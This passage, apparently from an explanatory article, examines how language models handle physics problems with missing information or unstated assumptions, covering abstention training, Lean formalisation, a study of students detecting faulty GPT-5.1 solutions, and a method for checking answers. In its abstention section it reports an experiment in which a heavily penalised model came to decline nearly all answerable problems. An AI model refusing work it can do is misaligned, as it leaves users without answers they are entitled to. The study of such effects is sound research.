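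Instructions also made a difference in this test. Somasekharan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with two prompts. One only told it to ask questions before starting, and the other told it to look for missing information and contradictions. With the more specific prompt, the model resolved contradictions through conversation 18 percentage points more often in fluid mechanics and 11 points more often in materials science. The effect on how it handled missing information varied more between fields.

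### Training models to admit that they cannot answer

Training could make models point out missing data without a special prompt. Rewarding "I don't know" on unanswerable problems worked for most of the small models Shi and colleagues trained, but that reply doesn't identify the missing data.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a model with 3 billion parameters to decline an unanswerable question and then name the missing information or ask for it. This makes the refusal easier to check, because a user can see the mistake if the model says the launch angle is missing when the text gives it. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes turning ordinary question sets into conversations in which a model gets further facts only by asking for them. A checklist of the necessary facts shows which ones the model failed to request, and training can use this to reward better questions.

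Such training can also make models refuse questions they could answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment with school-level mathematics problems, all of them answerable. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, about 70 percent of its answers were correct. At that accuracy, answering and declining earn the same on average if the penalty is about 2.3 points. After 100 training steps, the results on 500 new problems were:

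| Approximate penalty | Share of problems answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| 0.6 | 1–3% |
| 1.9 | 3% |
| 9.4 | 99% or more |

With the largest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, although answering them would have earned more reward than declining. The model seems to have learned to decline in general instead of only when it was likely to be wrong. With a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the break-even point, it kept answering, and within 40 steps its accuracy rose above the 75 percent needed to make answering worthwhile.

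These methods mainly address problems with missing information. To train a model not to assume a low speed in the passing-observer problem, developers would need to use complete problems and reward only answers that are also right at high speeds.

### Writing the problem in a formal language

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Each theorem lists its hypotheses, and Lean checks that every step follows from them and from results already proved, so a solver can't add an extra condition halfway through a proof. However, someone still has to translate the problem into Lean, and they can add a condition when they do.

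Suppose a cart of mass m moving at speed u hits a stationary cart of mass M head-on, and the collision conserves kinetic energy. The task is to find the first cart's speed afterwards. A translator might write this, with v and w for the carts' velocities after the collision:

```
theorem speed_after (m M u v w : ℝ)
    (hm : 0 < m) (hM : 0 < M) (hu : 0 < u)
    (momentum : m * u = m * v + M * w)
    (energy : m * u^2 = m * v^2 + M * w^2)
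    (rebound : v < 0) :
    |v| = (M - m) * u / (m + M)
```

This theorem is true, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. But the line labelled "rebound" assumes that the first cart bounces back, which isn't in the English problem. If a 2 kg cart moving at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg cart, the 2 kg cart continues forwards at 1 m/s. The formula gives −1 m/s, which is impossible for a speed.

The translator had a reason to add a line there, because the momentum and energy equations also allow v = u and w = 0, which would mean the carts never interacted. The collision rules this out, so the translator could have written v ≠ u. With that hypothesis, the answer is |m − M|u/(m + M), which is correct for all masses.

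Lean makes this error easier to find because a reader can compare each hypothesis with the English text, but Lean can't make that comparison itself. As Morgensztern and colleagues point out, a formal proof gives a very strong guarantee only once the formal statement has been accepted. An assumption can also be part of a definition. For example, the energy line relies on the licensed assumption of low speeds, but if the formula for kinetic energy came from a library, that assumption might not appear in the theorem's list of hypotheses.

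Contradictory problems are a further risk, because in Lean any conclusion follows from contradictory hypotheses. If someone translated Yang and Wang's impossible beam problem completely, Lean would accept a proof of any deflection. A translator can guard against this by finding numbers that satisfy every hypothesis, such as m = 1, M = 2, u = 3, v = −1 and w = 2 for the carts. The translator can also find unwarranted hypotheses by trying cases that fit the English problem. The 2 kg cart, for example, has v = 1 and w = 4, which satisfy the momentum and energy equations but not "rebound".

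Researchers have started to build collections of physics problems in Lean. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lean4Physics*, wrote 200 statements by hand from university textbooks and physics competitions. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, did best in their tests and proved 35 percent of the statements. For *FormalScience* (2026), one physics expert used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to produce 200 formal statements with complete proofs within a month for about $50. The 35 percent figure measures how well a model proves statements that people have already translated into Lean, so it doesn't show how often models add hypotheses when they translate.

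### Can people spot the errors?

Each of these remedies leaves some errors for the reader to find. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students two correct and two incorrect short solutions by GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice questions on mechanics and electromagnetism.

| Solutions | Accepted | Rejected |
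|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) | 70 of 76 (92.1%) |
| Right | 60 of 76 (78.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) |

The students were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, although one sentence in the paper's results section states the opposite. Students who used AI more often tended to judge the solutions less accurately (correlation −0.36). Those more confident in their ability to detect AI errors also tended to do worse, but that could be due to chance.

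Needless rejections can be a problem if most solutions are right. A student with these error rates who checked 100 solutions, ten of them wrong, would reject about nine of the wrong ones but also about 19 of the 90 correct ones. But the study used only four solutions, so the rates depend heavily on the questions. One of the correct solutions accounts for 12 of the 16 needless rejections.

The students may also have been more alert than usual, since the survey asked them about detecting AI errors. The study did not test answers with added assumptions. A student who knows the right option can reject a wrong one without finding the faulty step. An answer that depends on an added assumption may be harder to reject, because it can be right in the first few cases a reader tries.

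### How to check one answer

A reader can check a single answer without special software. Suppose a model is asked for the size of the friction force on a block of mass m that rests on a slope at an angle θ to the horizontal, where the coefficient of static friction is μ, and it answers μmg cos θ.

1. **Before reading the solution, list the stated conditions and the values they allow.** Check that the conditions can all hold at once and that nothing necessary is missing. Here the block is at rest, so tan θ can't be greater than μ. Otherwise, m, θ and μ can vary freely.
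2. **Find out when each formula in the solution applies.** The expression μmg cos θ is the greatest friction force that the slope can exert on the block. The actual force equals it only when the block is about to slip.
3. **Look for something that justifies each condition.** The text says that the block rests on the slope, which doesn't imply that it is about to slip. No convention of physics problems allows a solver to assume this either.
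4. **Try a case that the problem allows but the added condition excludes.** A 2 kg block with μ = 0.6 stays at rest on a 20-degree slope, because tan 20° is only 0.36. Gravity pulls it down the slope with a force of 6.7 N, but the model's answer gives a friction force of 11.1 N. With that much friction, the block would accelerate up the slope at about 2.2 m/s².
5. **Solve the problem again without the added condition, and account for every stated quantity.** The block is at rest, so friction must balance the pull of gravity along the slope, and the answer is mg sin θ. The coefficient μ drops out because it only determines whether the block can stay at rest. The model's answer agrees with this one only when tan θ = μ.
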